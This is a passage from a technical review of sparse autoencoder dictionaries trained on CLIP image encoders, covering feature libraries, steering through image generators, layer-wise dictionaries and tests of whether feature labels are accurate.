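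Daujotas published a library of about 50,000 live features. Each entry shows the images that activate the feature most strongly, the features that tend to be active with it, and the features that point in similar directions. The library includes features for golden retrievers, American robins, times of day, emotions, human relationships, political activity and visual styles. It also has features for two of something, three of something, and something being held. He also found features for nudity, kink, and sickness and injury, but chose not to link to them.

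Many of the features with the highest activations concern image borders, compression artefacts and slight differences in light or shadow, while features for dogs, objects, scenes and styles rank lower. A plain white border may help an encoder trained on captions to tell a product photo from a holiday snap, and so to pick the right caption.

ImageNet also influenced what the library contains. Its 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the dictionary could reduce its error by giving dogs many features. A concept that is common in LAION-2B but rare in ImageNet was unlikely to get a feature, even if bigG/14 represents it well. The library therefore lists directions that help describe ImageNet photographs and is not a full inventory of what the encoder represents. Daujotas planned to add images from LAION because he expected them to yield more features about style and beauty.

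### Steering through an image generator

Steering a final embedding normally reveals little, because the encoder has no later layers for the change to affect. To make the effects visible, Daujotas used Kandinsky 2.2, an open image generator that can produce a picture from a CLIP image embedding. To edit a photo, he encoded it, changed the activations of some features, rebuilt the embedding, added back the reconstruction error, and had Kandinsky generate a new picture.

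He added the error back because the pictures looked worse without it, which he attributes to a loss of "aesthetic information". So the 12% of variance the dictionary doesn't explain includes things people can see. Because he restored the error, the quality of the edited pictures is not evidence that the dictionary is complete.

Daujotas transferred the subject of one photo to another, changed the time of day, changed the number of subjects, and combined hundreds of edits in one picture. Several active features usually seemed to represent much the same thing, but raising just one of them far enough still produced the edit. He reports that people with little training learned to use the tool, but he gives no figures.

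One person who tried the tool was less satisfied, commenting under the post that adding some 15 to 20 features quickly pushed the generator far from the inputs it can handle. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar problem with another generator, UnCLIP. Starting from a white image, its plain sparse autoencoder tended to produce noisier pictures than a version modified for steering. Kandinsky may tolerate such edits better, or Daujotas's edits may have stayed closer to ordinary embeddings because they started from real photos.

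To compare features at a glance, Daujotas made an icon for each one. He took a standard template picture, set the feature to 7.5 times the highest activation it reached on any image, and generated the resulting picture. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 random icons clearly showed the intended change. Many of the failures were features for text or fine compression artefacts, whose icons hardly differed from the template.

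Google's Gemini model then wrote a label for each feature from the top images, the template and the icon. The reviewer rated 63% of a random sample of 200 labels as good or great. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 83% to 92% for the icons and 56% to 69% for the labels. Both figures also depend on one person's judgement, which is a larger source of uncertainty.

I would also not treat the icon as an independent check on the label, because Gemini had the icon as input when it wrote the label. No real image activates a feature at 7.5 times its maximum, so the icon may show something that the feature never produces at ordinary strength. Some labels express a concern about a feature's images and leave out what the images have in common. For example, Gemini labelled one feature "Harmful stereotypes", but the commenter mentioned above found that it seemed to respond to casual photos of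 trans women in nice dresses.

Successful steering shows that a direction in bigG/14's embedding carries information that another network can use, but not that finding such directions requires a sparse autoencoder. One could also subtract the average embedding of daytime photos from that of night-time photos and steer with the difference. Daujotas reports no comparison with directions found this way, with random directions, or with the embedding's own coordinates. According to another comment, Gabriel Goh, who led the work on multimodal neurons, has remarked that CLIP's neurons are surprisingly sparse. If so, single neurons might be a stronger baseline here than in language models.

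### Retraining on images from LAION-2B

For the follow-up, Daujotas trained several dictionaries on 5 million image embeddings from LAION-2B. He knew of no good measure of interpretability, so he chose one by looking at samples of their icons. It has 81,920 features, 64 times the embedding's 1,280 dimensions, and 60,620 of them are alive. About 60 are active on an average image, so the average live feature activates on roughly one image in a thousand.

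The explained variance fell from 88% to 65%, which Daujotas plausibly attributes to the greater variety of LAION-2B images. The smaller dictionary size does not explain the drop, since the two dictionaries have nearly the same number of live features. But he never stated the L0 of the ImageNet dictionary, although readers asked for it. If that dictionary used 200 features per image, for example, its looser limit could account for much of the difference. The published figures are not enough to separate the two causes.

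Daujotas's post names the encoder as g/14, but it was almost certainly bigG/14. He reports embeddings of 1,280 numbers, which is the width of bigG/14's, whereas g/14 has 1,024 numbers in its final embedding and 1,408 in its residual stream. The dictionary's size, 81,920, is 64 × 1,280, while 64 × 1,024 would be 65,536. He also used Kandinsky 2.2 again, which had worked with bigG/14's embeddings in June, and a generator built for vectors of 1,280 numbers cannot take vectors of 1,024. The error doesn't affect his point that the encoder and the dictionary were trained on the same dataset, since both g/14 and bigG/14 were trained on LAION-2B.

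### Grouping features

The new dictionary often had several active features for what looked like a single subject, such as several for cats or several for patterns. Daujotas argues that they are not redundant because each represents a particular nuance. Sparser dictionaries merged them into more general features, but reconstructed the embeddings less accurately. He kept the finer features and grouped them for the user, with a separate grouping for each picture:

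1. Encode the picture and list its active features, with their directions $w_j$ and strengths $f_j$.
2. Scale every direction to length 1.
3. Sort the directions into $k$ clusters with spherical k-means. This algorithm assigns each direction to the cluster centre at the smallest angle, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Stronger features count for more in the average.
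4. Repeat step 3 for a range of values of $k$, and keep the largest one for which the activations in every cluster add up to at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$k = \max\Big\{k' : \min_i \sum_{j\in C_i} f_j \ge \tau\Big\}$$

Here $C_i$ is the $i$-th cluster. Suppose a picture of a cat on misty grass has three cat features with strengths 12, 9 and 4, two grass features with strengths 8 and 3, and a fog feature with strength 2. Three clusters might separate the subjects, with totals of 25, 11 and 2. At $\tau = 5$, the fog cluster is too weak, and splitting the other clusters wouldn't change that. Two clusters might put fog with grass, for totals of 25 and 13, and both pass. At $\tau = 20$, the grass and fog cluster is also too weak, so all the features end up in one cluster. Daujotas found 5 and 20 the most useful thresholds for this dictionary.

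The user can then turn a whole group up or down. Multiplying the activations in group $C$ by a factor $c$ changes the embedding $x$ to

$$x' = x + (c-1)\sum_{j\in C} f_j(x)\,w_j$$

The features in a group sum to a single vector that depends on the picture. Steering a group therefore moves the embedding along one direction, as steering a single feature does, but that direction is not in the dictionary. The "cat" group in the next picture may consist of different features in different proportions. If people find these groups easier to work with than single features, the dictionary has divided the embedding more finely than people would. That would not mean that the encoder itself uses the groups as units.

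The threshold makes sense only if a feature's activation reflects its importance. Daujotas gives examples that support this. Lowering fog features thins the fog, and lowering the features for an animal makes it smaller until it disappears. Dreyer and colleagues found a less consistent relationship in other encoders. They set features to zero one after another and measured how much worse the image matched its class name. Removing the most active features first reduced the match less than following a ranking that also accounted for how strongly each feature affected the match. In an L/14 trained on DataComp and an H/14 trained on DFN-5B, another image-text dataset, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the match or even lowered it. These results don't contradict Daujotas's examples, because a feature could affect how a generated picture looks without affecting the match to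 a class name. But they make activation a risky measure of importance for any purpose other than image generation.

Daujotas reports that group edits also work in Stable Cascade, another image generator. He gives no ratings this time, and says he focused on samples he expected to be interesting, so he may have missed unexpected behaviour. A rating of 200 random groups, like the earlier one for icons, would have made the two approaches easier to compare.

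### CLIP-Scope: eight layers of L/14

The CLIP-Scope dictionaries were trained on the residual stream of L/14 at layers 2, 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 20 and 22. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal trained each one using TopK with $k = 32$ on all 257 tokens of about 4.5 million images (1.2 billion tokens). They published the weights, the training code, and checkpoints saved about every 100 million tokens, which others could use to study how features develop during training.

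Two details in the documentation need correcting. It gives the expansion factor as 16, but 65,536 features for a residual stream of 1,024 numbers is a factor of 64. A factor of 16 would fit the 4,096 numbers inside each MLP, which these dictionaries don't use. The documentation also gives the training data as "Laion-2b", but links to a dataset named laion2B-multi-joined-translated-to-en, which, judging by its name, is the translated version of LAION-2B-multi. L/14 was trained on the English subset of LAION-5B, so these are mostly not its training images and are the wrong place to search for the origin of a feature.

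Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal report these figures, except for the fourth column, which follows from the two before it:

| Layer | Squared error per token | Explained variance | Error ÷ (1 − explained variance) | Features active on the class token | Sorting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 268 | 76.3% | 1,131 | 0.1% | – |
| 5 | 354 | 66.5% | 1,058 | 0.3% | – |
| 8 | 358 | 64.2% | 999 | 1.1% | – |
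| 11 | 321 | 67.4% | 985 | 4.2% | 73.3% |
| 14 | 320 | 68.9% | 1,028 | 7.9% | 74.3% |
| 17 | 261 | 73.1% | 971 | 14.8% | 86.9% |
| 20 | 278 | 70.6% | 946 | 20.4% | 91.5% |
| 22 | 300 | 68.4% | 949 | 15.9% | 86.4% |

Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal normalised each of the 1,024 numbers in the residual stream to a variance of 1 before training. The fourth column indicates that they also measured the error and the explained variance on the normalised numbers. Dividing the error by (1 − explained variance) gives approximately the total variance, which is about 1,024 in every layer, or 1 for each number. Normalised activations would give this total automatically, but raw activations would be unlikely to give it eight times, since every layer adds its output to the stream.

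After normalisation, a number that hardly varies in the encoder counts as much toward the score as one that varies a great deal. A dictionary that reconstructs most numbers well but misses a few that vary widely could score about 70% here and much less on the raw activations. The reverse is also possible. The explained variance therefore doesn't indicate how well L/14 would work with the reconstructions in place of its activations, and the documentation reports no test of this.

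Almost none of the features are dead. Layer 2 has the most dead features, about 60 out of 65,536. But the dictionaries consist mostly of features for patch tokens, which made up 256 of every 257 training vectors. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal ran 500,000 images through each dictionary and counted how many of the first 2,048 features activated on the class token for at least ten images. Only two did at layer 2, compared with 417 at layer 20. If the first 2,048 features are typical, the whole layer 20 dictionary has about 13,000 such features. The early layers therefore have few features for studying whole images through the class token, despite having few dead features.

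They also found that patch tokens near the edge of the image are easier to reconstruct than those near the centre. They attribute this to the centre usually holding the main subject and so containing more information.

CLIP-Scope has no library of labelled features like the one for bigG/14. Its documentation shows the top images for three hand-picked features per layer, which is too few to say what the dictionaries contain overall. The sorting test is the main evidence that their features are interpretable.

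### The sorting test

The sorting test measures whether a judge who has seen images that activate each of two features can tell which feature a new image activates. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal adapted it from a test Anthropic designed for language models, and used GPT-4o as the judge. For each of the two features, they show GPT-4o a grid of the nine images that activate the feature most strongly. They then show it another image that activates only one of the features and ask which one. Random guessing would be right half the time.

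For each layer, they took the first 100 features that were active on the class token in the sense above and drew 500 random pairs from them. Accuracy rose from 73% at layer 11 to 91% at layer 20, then fell to 86% at layer 22. If we assume that GPT-4o guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right feature, it recognised the feature about 47% of the time at layer 11 and 83% at layer 20. Their announcement, *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests layer 20 as an alternative to layer 22, which earlier studies had used more often. It also warns that none of the findings have been demonstrated "to a high degree of rigor".

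The difference between the middle and late layers is large, but layer 20's lead over its neighbours is less certain. A lead of about five points would be roughly two and a half standard errors if the 500 pairs were independent, but each feature appears in about ten pairs, so a few unusually clear or unclear features could shift the result. The reported standard deviations don't settle this, because they come from drawing 400 of the same 500 results five times. Those draws overlap heavily, so they vary less than results from new features would.

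The method requires at least 100 active features, so layers 2, 5 and 8 have no score. Layer 11 does have a score, but its published share of active features corresponds to only 85 out of 2,048. Either the score comes from fewer than 100 features or one of the numbers is wrong.

High accuracy is also easier to reach than it may seem, because two random features usually have very different subjects. Suppose one feature seems to respond to golden retrievers in snow and the other to book covers. GPT-4o will sort any dog picture correctly, whether the first feature actually responds to golden retrievers, all dogs, or snow. Distinguishing a golden retriever feature from a Labrador feature would be much harder, but a random draw rarely produces such similar pairs.

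Duplicates could make the test even easier. If the new image is a copy or near-copy of one of the nine in the grid, GPT-4o could match the two without identifying what the feature represents. Removing these duplicates before choosing the images would show how much of the accuracy depends on them.

### Dictionaries for attention heads

*Label-Free Localization* takes a different approach by giving every attention head its own features. Let $x_i$ be the output of head $i$ before the layer combines its heads, and $o$ the combined output that the layer adds to the residual stream. With $h$ heads, the dictionary computes

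$$z = \text{TopK}\big([W_1x_1,\dots,W_hx_h] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\lVert o - \hat{o}\rVert^2$. Each matrix $W_i$ sees only one head, so every feature belongs to a known head. The decoder is shared, and TopK keeps the 128 strongest features across all heads. A network like this is called a transcoder because it predicts a later vector instead of rebuilding its input. The paper trained one for each layer in the last fifth of B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14 and bigG/14, all on ImageNet images.

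The late heads contain two quite different kinds of features. Some respond to objects, such as mallards or film cameras, and the images that activate them look alike. Others respond to text in otherwise unrelated pictures, on product labels, book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques. Two scores separate them:

- The **Clarity Score** is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature. It is high when the images look alike.
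- The **normalised Text Attribution Score** compares how strongly text patches and other patches support the feature, using pictures with text added at a known place. It runs from 0 (only other patches) to 1 (only text).

In B/16, one text feature shown in the paper scores 0.23 for clarity and 0.92 for text, while one object feature scores 0.70 for clarity and 0.07 for text. These examples were chosen from the extremes, and many heads fall in between.

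Whole heads seem to respond to the appearance of writing, whether or not it is readable. Replacing real words with scrambled characters left the ranking of heads by text score almost unchanged in B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98) and fairly similar in H/14 (0.79). But individual features can be more selective. In a test that added 100 different words to a set of images, 69% of the text features in B/16's last layer had the same word on at least half of their top ten images.

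Keeping the heads apart makes reconstruction slightly worse. An ordinary dictionary of the same size left 6.8% to 9.4% of the variance unexplained in B/16, compared with 8.8% to 12.0% for the version with separate heads. However, features in the ordinary dictionary drew on many heads, and the largest contributing head accounted for only 10% to 14% of a feature's strength across B/16 and H/14. This supports the earlier suggestion that several heads can write along one feature's direction, and it means that one usually can't assign an ordinary feature to a single head.

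The paper used the scores to choose heads, then stopped the class token from attending to image patches in those heads. Averaged over the five encoders, accuracy on RTA-100, the typographic attack set used earlier, rose from 55.1% to 69.9% with heads chosen by clarity and to 66.1% with Hufe and colleagues' method. Accuracy on clean images fell by one point. Choosing heads at random can work nearly as well. On a synthetic set of attacks, the best of 20 random choices in bigG/14 raised accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 12.8 for heads chosen by clarity. The average random choice lowered it by 3.7 points.

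This success is only weak evidence for the dictionaries. The intervention disables whole heads, so it doesn't test individual features. Directly measuring how much each head relies on text patches, without a dictionary, ranked the heads about as well. That ranking correlated with the measured effect of disabling each head at 0.65 in B/16 and 0.40 in H/14, compared with 0.71 and 0.40 for the dictionary-based Clarity Score. The Clarity Score's practical advantage is that it needs no pictures with added text. Retraining the B/16 dictionaries twice gave almost the same ranking of heads, but this doesn't show that the retrained dictionaries contain the same features.

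### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The ImageNet dictionary's 88%, its successor's 65% and CLIP-Scope's 64% to 76% are not directly comparable, because each figure describes a different task. A final embedding is one summary of a picture, while CLIP-Scope has to reconstruct every token, including those for patches of plain wall. The images also differ in variety, and CLIP-Scope's figures apply to normalised activations. The attention dictionaries reconstruct only what one attention layer adds to the residual stream, and they can use 128 features for an output that, in B/16, has 768 numbers.

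L0, the number of active features, differs just as much. The follow-up dictionary uses about 60 features for a whole image, while CLIP-Scope uses 32 for each of 257 tokens, or 8,224 activations per image. CLIP-Scope is therefore sparser per token but more than a hundred times denser per image.

That difference also helps explain the dead features. With 8,224 activations per image spread over 65,536 features, the average CLIP-Scope feature activates about once every eight images, so few features are likely to go long without activating. The definitions of "dead" also differ. For his ImageNet dictionary, Daujotas counts a feature as alive if it activates on any of the 1.4 million images. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated in the last 10 million tokens, or about 39,000 images. A feature that activates on one image in 100,000 would almost certainly be alive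 by Daujotas's definition, but would have about a two-in-three chance of being dead by Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal's.

The interpretability ratings aren't comparable either. The score of 91% on the sorting test can be compared with a chance level of 50%, but nobody knows how many icons the reviewer would have called clear if the features had been random directions.

The two Daujotas dictionaries are the easiest to compare fairly, because both have public weights and both appear to take the final embedding of bigG/14 as input. Running them on the same new images, half from ImageNet and half from LAION-2B, would give the missing L0 and show how much of the drop from 88% to 65% is due to the images.

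## Do the features mean what their labels say?

A feature's label usually starts as a guess that a person or a language model makes from the images that activate the feature most strongly. Suppose the top twenty images of one feature all show sunny beaches, and someone labels it "beach". Every one of these pictures also contains sand, a horizon and a lot of blue, and the feature may respond to any of them. The label amounts to four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

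1. The images that activate the feature most strongly look alike.
2. The label predicts what happens on new images: beaches activate the feature, and other scenes don't.
3. The feature responds to the part of the image that shows the beach.
4. Changing the feature's strength changes the encoder's output as one would expect for "beach".

### Do the top images look alike?

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* introduces a score for how monosemantic a single feature is, and a benchmark based on a large user study to align the evaluation with human perception. In OpenAI's CLIP encoders, dictionary features scored much better than the original neurons. Sparsity and the number of features affected the score most.

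This is good evidence that dictionaries sort images into more uniform groups than neurons do. It doesn't support any particular label, because a feature can respond to a single concept and still have the wrong label. The beach feature would do well whether it responds to sand, horizons or blue, since its top images share all three.

The images that activate a feature most strongly are more useful for rejecting a label than for confirming it. Stevens and colleagues looked for a Brazil feature in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, and found one that activated on their pictures of Brazil. But the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps, so they concluded that the feature doesn't reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

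### Does the label predict new activations?

More pictures of sunny beaches won't settle what the beach feature responds to. The useful pictures are those on which the possible labels disagree:

| Picture | "Beach" | "Sand" | "Horizon" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny sandy beach | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Desert under a grey sky | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sandpit seen from above | no | yes | no | no |
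| Open sea on a clear day | no | no | yes | yes |
| Blue wall | no | no | no | yes |
| Pebble beach in fog | yes | no | no | no |

Stevens and colleagues tested a feature from OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 on a few such near misses. It activated on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. That makes "South America" and "flag" unlikely labels. Another feature activated on crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. These examples are convincing, but Stevens and colleagues found them by hand and didn't estimate how many of the dictionary's 24,576 features would pass the same test.

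In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) automate the search for near misses. For each of a feature's top images, they find the most similar image that activates the feature less than average. For the beach feature, this might be a picture of the open sea.

One way to label a feature is to show a vision-language model the feature's top images alongside a comparison set, then ask what is present in the top images and missing from the others. In a test on 200 features from a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-XL, with three labels per feature, the 600 answers contained 529 different labels on average, compared with 390 when the model saw only the top images. The labels made with the comparison set also matched the features' activations better for all but one of the vision-language models tested.

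Second, they use the pairs to choose among candidate labels. Let $\phi^+$ be the CLIP vector of a top image and $\phi^-$ that of its near miss, both of length 1. They subtract part of what the two share,

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,(\phi^+\cdot\phi^-)\,\phi^-$$

then add up the results over all pairs, weighted by activation, and pick the label whose text vector has the largest dot product with the sum. The setting $\gamma$ runs from 0 (no subtraction) to 1.

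In two dimensions, let the first number stand for sea and the second for sand. A beach photo has the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and its near miss, the open sea, has $(1, 0)$. The candidate labels then score as follows:

| Label | Vector | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beach" | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| "sand" | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "sea" | (1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

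Subtracting the near miss at full strength rules out "sea", but the choice between "beach" and "sand" depends on $\gamma$. The same happens with real features. One feature has spiders in nearly all its top images, and other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". With the contrasting images, the label became "spider web", which fits better because the fifth-strongest image shows a web with no spider. For another feature, full subtraction turned "elephant" into "elephant tree", a plant. The near misses were other animals in similar surroundings, so the method subtracted the animal along with the landscape. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the label was "African elephant".

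### Measuring how well labels predict

Bouanani and colleagues tested their labels on two public dictionaries from *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit for studying vision and video models. The toolkit includes more than 80 trained dictionaries, with sets for every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. Each dictionary has 49,152 features and was trained in one pass over ImageNet. Some cover all tokens, and others cover only the class token or only the patch tokens. The Prisma paper doesn't state which image-text pairs the ViT-B/32 was trained on, so its results can't count as evidence about encoders trained on LAION-2B.

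For each dictionary, Bouanani and colleagues took the 200 features with the highest average activation and chose labels from the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They then computed three scores:

- **Activation on generated images.** An image generator produces pictures from the label. The score is the feature's average activation on them, as a percentage of its highest activation on real images.
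- **Separation.** This is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random COCO photo does. Chance is 0.5.
- **Correlation.** SigLIP, another image-text model, rates how well each real image fits the label. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the feature's activations.

| Dictionary | Labelling method | Activation on generated images | Separation | Correlation |
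|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | SemanticLens (top images only) | 50.4% | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| TopK | Linear Explanations (all activations) | 53.7% | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| TopK | Contrasting images, $\gamma = 1$ | 57.2% | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| L1 penalty | SemanticLens | 29.0% | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| L1 penalty | Linear Explanations | 29.2% | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| L1 penalty | Contrasting images, $\gamma = 1$ | 34.7% | 0.78 | 0.23 |

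Contrasting images raise the first score, but the choice of dictionary matters more than the labelling method. Both dictionaries are for the same layer of the same encoder. According to the Prisma release, the L1 dictionary explains 98.4% of the variance with 1,405 active features per token, while the TopK dictionary explains 78% with 64. The L1 dictionary therefore reconstructs the activations better, but its features are harder to label.

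Separation is the easiest of the three scores to do well on. A generated picture of a beach usually contains sand, a horizon and blue, so it would activate the feature under any of the four readings, and few random photos would. CLIP-Scope's sorting test is easy for a similar reason.

The correlations are much less impressive. A correlation of 0.30 means that the label accounts for about 9% of the variation in the feature's activation across real images. Even a perfect label would score below 1 because SigLIP's ratings contain errors, but these labels still leave much of the variation unexplained. One reason may be that labels describe the strongest activations best. When Bouanani and colleagues gave SemanticLens the top 100 images of each feature instead of the top 30, its first score on the TopK dictionary fell from 50.4% to 44.5%.

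They ran no tests with people, and they acknowledge that a label can score well on all these measures and still be unintuitive.

### Does the feature respond to the named part of the image?

A dictionary for patch tokens gives each feature a heat map, with one activation for every patch. As with the maps of patch contributions, attention has already brought information from elsewhere in the image into each patch's token, so a beach feature whose map highlights the sand may not be responding only to the sand.

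Let $e$ be the direction that detects the feature, so that a patch token $z_i$ scores $e\cdot z_i$. After one attention head, and leaving normalisation aside, the score becomes

$$e\cdot z_i' = e\cdot z_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, e\cdot W z_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is how strongly patch $i$ attends to patch $j$. Suppose a patch of sand scores 1 from its own content and gains 3 from patches of sea. The heat map shows a 4 on the sand, though three quarters of the evidence came from the water. In a late layer, this has happened many times over.

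Heat maps are especially misleading at outlier tokens, the few patch tokens in large vision transformers that have unusually long vectors. These tokens tend to appear on plain background, and earlier studies found that they hold little information about their own patch and a lot about the whole image. If an outlier token on empty sky encodes that the image shows a beach, the heat map for a "beach" feature will highlight the sky, and someone may label the feature "blue".

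Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured how much of this affects single features. They call the extent of the image from which a feature gathers its evidence its information scope. Their examples come from three of OpenAI's CLIP encoders: B/16, L/14 and a version of L/14 for larger images. For each encoder, they trained a dictionary on the patch tokens of the last layer, with about 30 active features per token. They then scored each feature in four steps:

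1. Take the five images that activate it most strongly.
2. Cut two overlapping crops from each image, one shifted by a single patch diagonally. Nearly all the patches appear in both crops with identical pixels.
3. Compute the feature's heat map for both crops, keep the shared patches, and scale each map so that it adds up to 1.
4. Measure how far the activation has moved between the two maps.

Step 4 uses the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the activation must move to turn one map into the other. Dividing it by the diagonal of the shared grid and averaging over the five images gives the Contextual Dependency Score. In L/14, the shared grid is 15 × 15 patches, with a diagonal of $15\sqrt{2} \approx 21.2$. The beach feature scores 0 if its activation stays on the same patch of sand in both crops, and 6 / 21.2 = 0.28 if all its activation moves to a patch six places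 away.

Most features had low scores, but each encoder also had a separate group with high scores. Using a threshold chosen for each encoder, Ro and colleagues placed 29% of the features in B/16, 15% in L/14 and 32% in the larger-image L/14 in the high group. In L/14, these features responded more than 60 times as strongly to outlier tokens as to other tokens. For high-scoring features, where the heat map lights up is a poor guide to what the feature responds to. In the examples that Ro and colleagues show, these features' top images also had less in common, although some still formed a coherent group.

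A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the score only measures whether the activation stays on the same part of the picture when the crop shifts. Suppose a feature activates on sand only when there is sea elsewhere in the picture. Shifting the crop by one patch leaves the sea in view, so the activation stays on the sand and the score is close to 0, even though the feature depends on something many patches away.

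Ro and colleagues also removed each group of features from the patch tokens and trained new classifiers on what was left. In L/14, removing the low-scoring features reduced performance at labelling the regions of an image from 26.7% to 13.9% overlap with the true regions, while removing the high-scoring ones barely changed it (26.4%). This fits the idea that low-scoring features hold local detail, but the low group is also much larger, with 27,887 features to the high group's 4,881. Because the encoder discards the patch tokens, the result doesn't show how either group affects CLIP's own predictions.

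Editing the picture would test the claim about location more directly. One could cover the sea and check whether the activation on the sand remains, then cover the sand and leave the sea. If covering the sea removes the activation, "sand" is the wrong label, even if the heat map outlines the sand neatly. An image with a grey rectangle over the sea would be unusual input for the encoder, so it would be safer to replace the sea with several different things, such as grass, rock and a car park.

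### Does changing the feature change the output as the label predicts?

Stevens and colleagues organise their tests as an observation, a hypothesis and an intervention. In their main CLIP example, the encoder and a classifier identify a bird as a blue jay. The researchers select the patches on the bird's wing, and the images that most activate the strongest feature there suggest that it represents "blue feathers". When they reduce this feature, the prediction changes to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

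This result is more persuasive than a loss of accuracy alone would be, because the label can also be used to predict which kind of bird should replace the blue jay. But the nutcracker may already have been the classifier's second choice, in which case anything that lowered the score for "blue jay" would have produced the same answer. Reducing other features on the same patches by the same amount would test this.

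Stevens and colleagues also ran a test close to the beach example, on DINOv2 instead of CLIP. A classifier assigned a surface type to every patch of a picture. When they suppressed a feature labelled "sand" across the whole picture, the classifier's labels for the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while its labels for the other patches hardly changed. Suppressing a feature for blue or for horizons would be unlikely to produce that pattern. For both encoders, they offer examples and interactive demonstrations instead of success rates.

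*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports that changing features in CLIP's image encoder changes the answers of LLaVA, a language model that receives images through such an encoder. The language model itself was not modified.

Joseph and colleagues provide the largest count, from a CLIP ViT-B/32 whose training data they don't specify. They set one feature to a fixed strength on every token and recorded how the encoder's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. With $P$ and $\tilde{P}$ for the probabilities before and after, the steerability of feature $f$ is in effect

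$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde{P}_{i,v} - P_{i,v}\big)^2$$

where $i$ runs over the images $I$ and $v$ over the words. If every word starts near zero and steering divides all the probability equally among $n$ words, $S_f$ is about $1/n$. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if $S_f$ exceeds 0.1, which corresponds to ten words or fewer.

In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 features (11%) passed. About 100 of these moved all or nearly all the probability to one word. One, for example, always produced "dragon". The 89% of features that failed either had little effect or spread the probability over many words.

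A steerable feature may still be mislabelled or respond to several unrelated concepts. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would count as steerable. One of their real features resembles the beach example. The words it promoted most included "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "floor", but also "ring" and "mouse". They consider this list coherent and suspect that the right word was missing from the vocabulary. Someone who had labelled the feature "beach" from its top images would have reason to change the label to "sand", but would still have to explain why the feature promotes "mouse".

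The steering experiment used a strength of 150, beyond which nothing more changed. Steering this strongly in the last layer is less informative than it looks, because the result hardly depends on the image. No attention follows that layer, so only the class token $x$ affects the output. Adding a feature's direction $w$ at a large strength $s$ gives $x + s\,w$, which normalisation rescales to almost the same vector for every image. The result then depends on which word vectors lie closest to the feature's direction. This is useful for naming a direction and for checking a name that came from top images. Learning how the encoder uses a feature would require steering at ordinary strengths in an earlier layer.

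Joseph and colleagues also report that features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the original neurons. Both figures come from a 25% sample, which is about 12,300 features but only 192 neurons. The neurons gave access to more words per direction, with one for every four neurons compared with one for every 22 features. The dictionary gives access to more words in total because it has 64 times as many directions. Repeating the count with 12,300 random directions would be worthwhile, since each of these also has a closest word.

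### Do practical gains confirm the labels?

If removing a "blond hair" feature stops an encoder from confusing hair colour with gender, that seems to be useful evidence that the label is right. Joseph and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, and Waterbirds, a dataset with misleading backgrounds. The CelebA task was to classify gender without relying on blond hair. The researchers set to zero every feature whose average activation was higher by some margin when the unwanted property was present, and chose the margin using separate validation images.

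| Worst-group accuracy | Before | Strict selection | Up to 4% loss allowed in other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% |

These are the best results over all layers and several dictionaries. The CelebA accuracies change in steps of 0.56 points, which fits a group of 180 pictures, so the strict gain amounts to six faces. On Waterbirds, the gain is also smaller than the 25 points from ablating location heads in the LAION-2B L/14, though the encoders and starting points differ. Removing random features changed almost nothing, but a random feature is inactive on most pictures, so removing it would rarely have any effect. A better comparison would remove features that are as active on the same photos as the ones chosen for removal.

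To defend against typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues removed 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer. Some of these features activated more when the researchers pasted a word onto the image, and others pointed in directions similar to those features. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 54% to 79% on a dataset by Materzyńska and colleagues, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, which adds a learned token to the class names, reached 73% and 83% on the same two datasets.

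These experiments show that the removed features carried information about hair, backgrounds or text. They don't test the labels, because the selection used only activations on sorted images. On Waterbirds, the beach feature would probably be selected for water backgrounds whether it responds to sand, horizons or blue. Joseph and colleagues show top images for the selected features, and these fit the unwanted property, but checking that fit repeats the similarity test.

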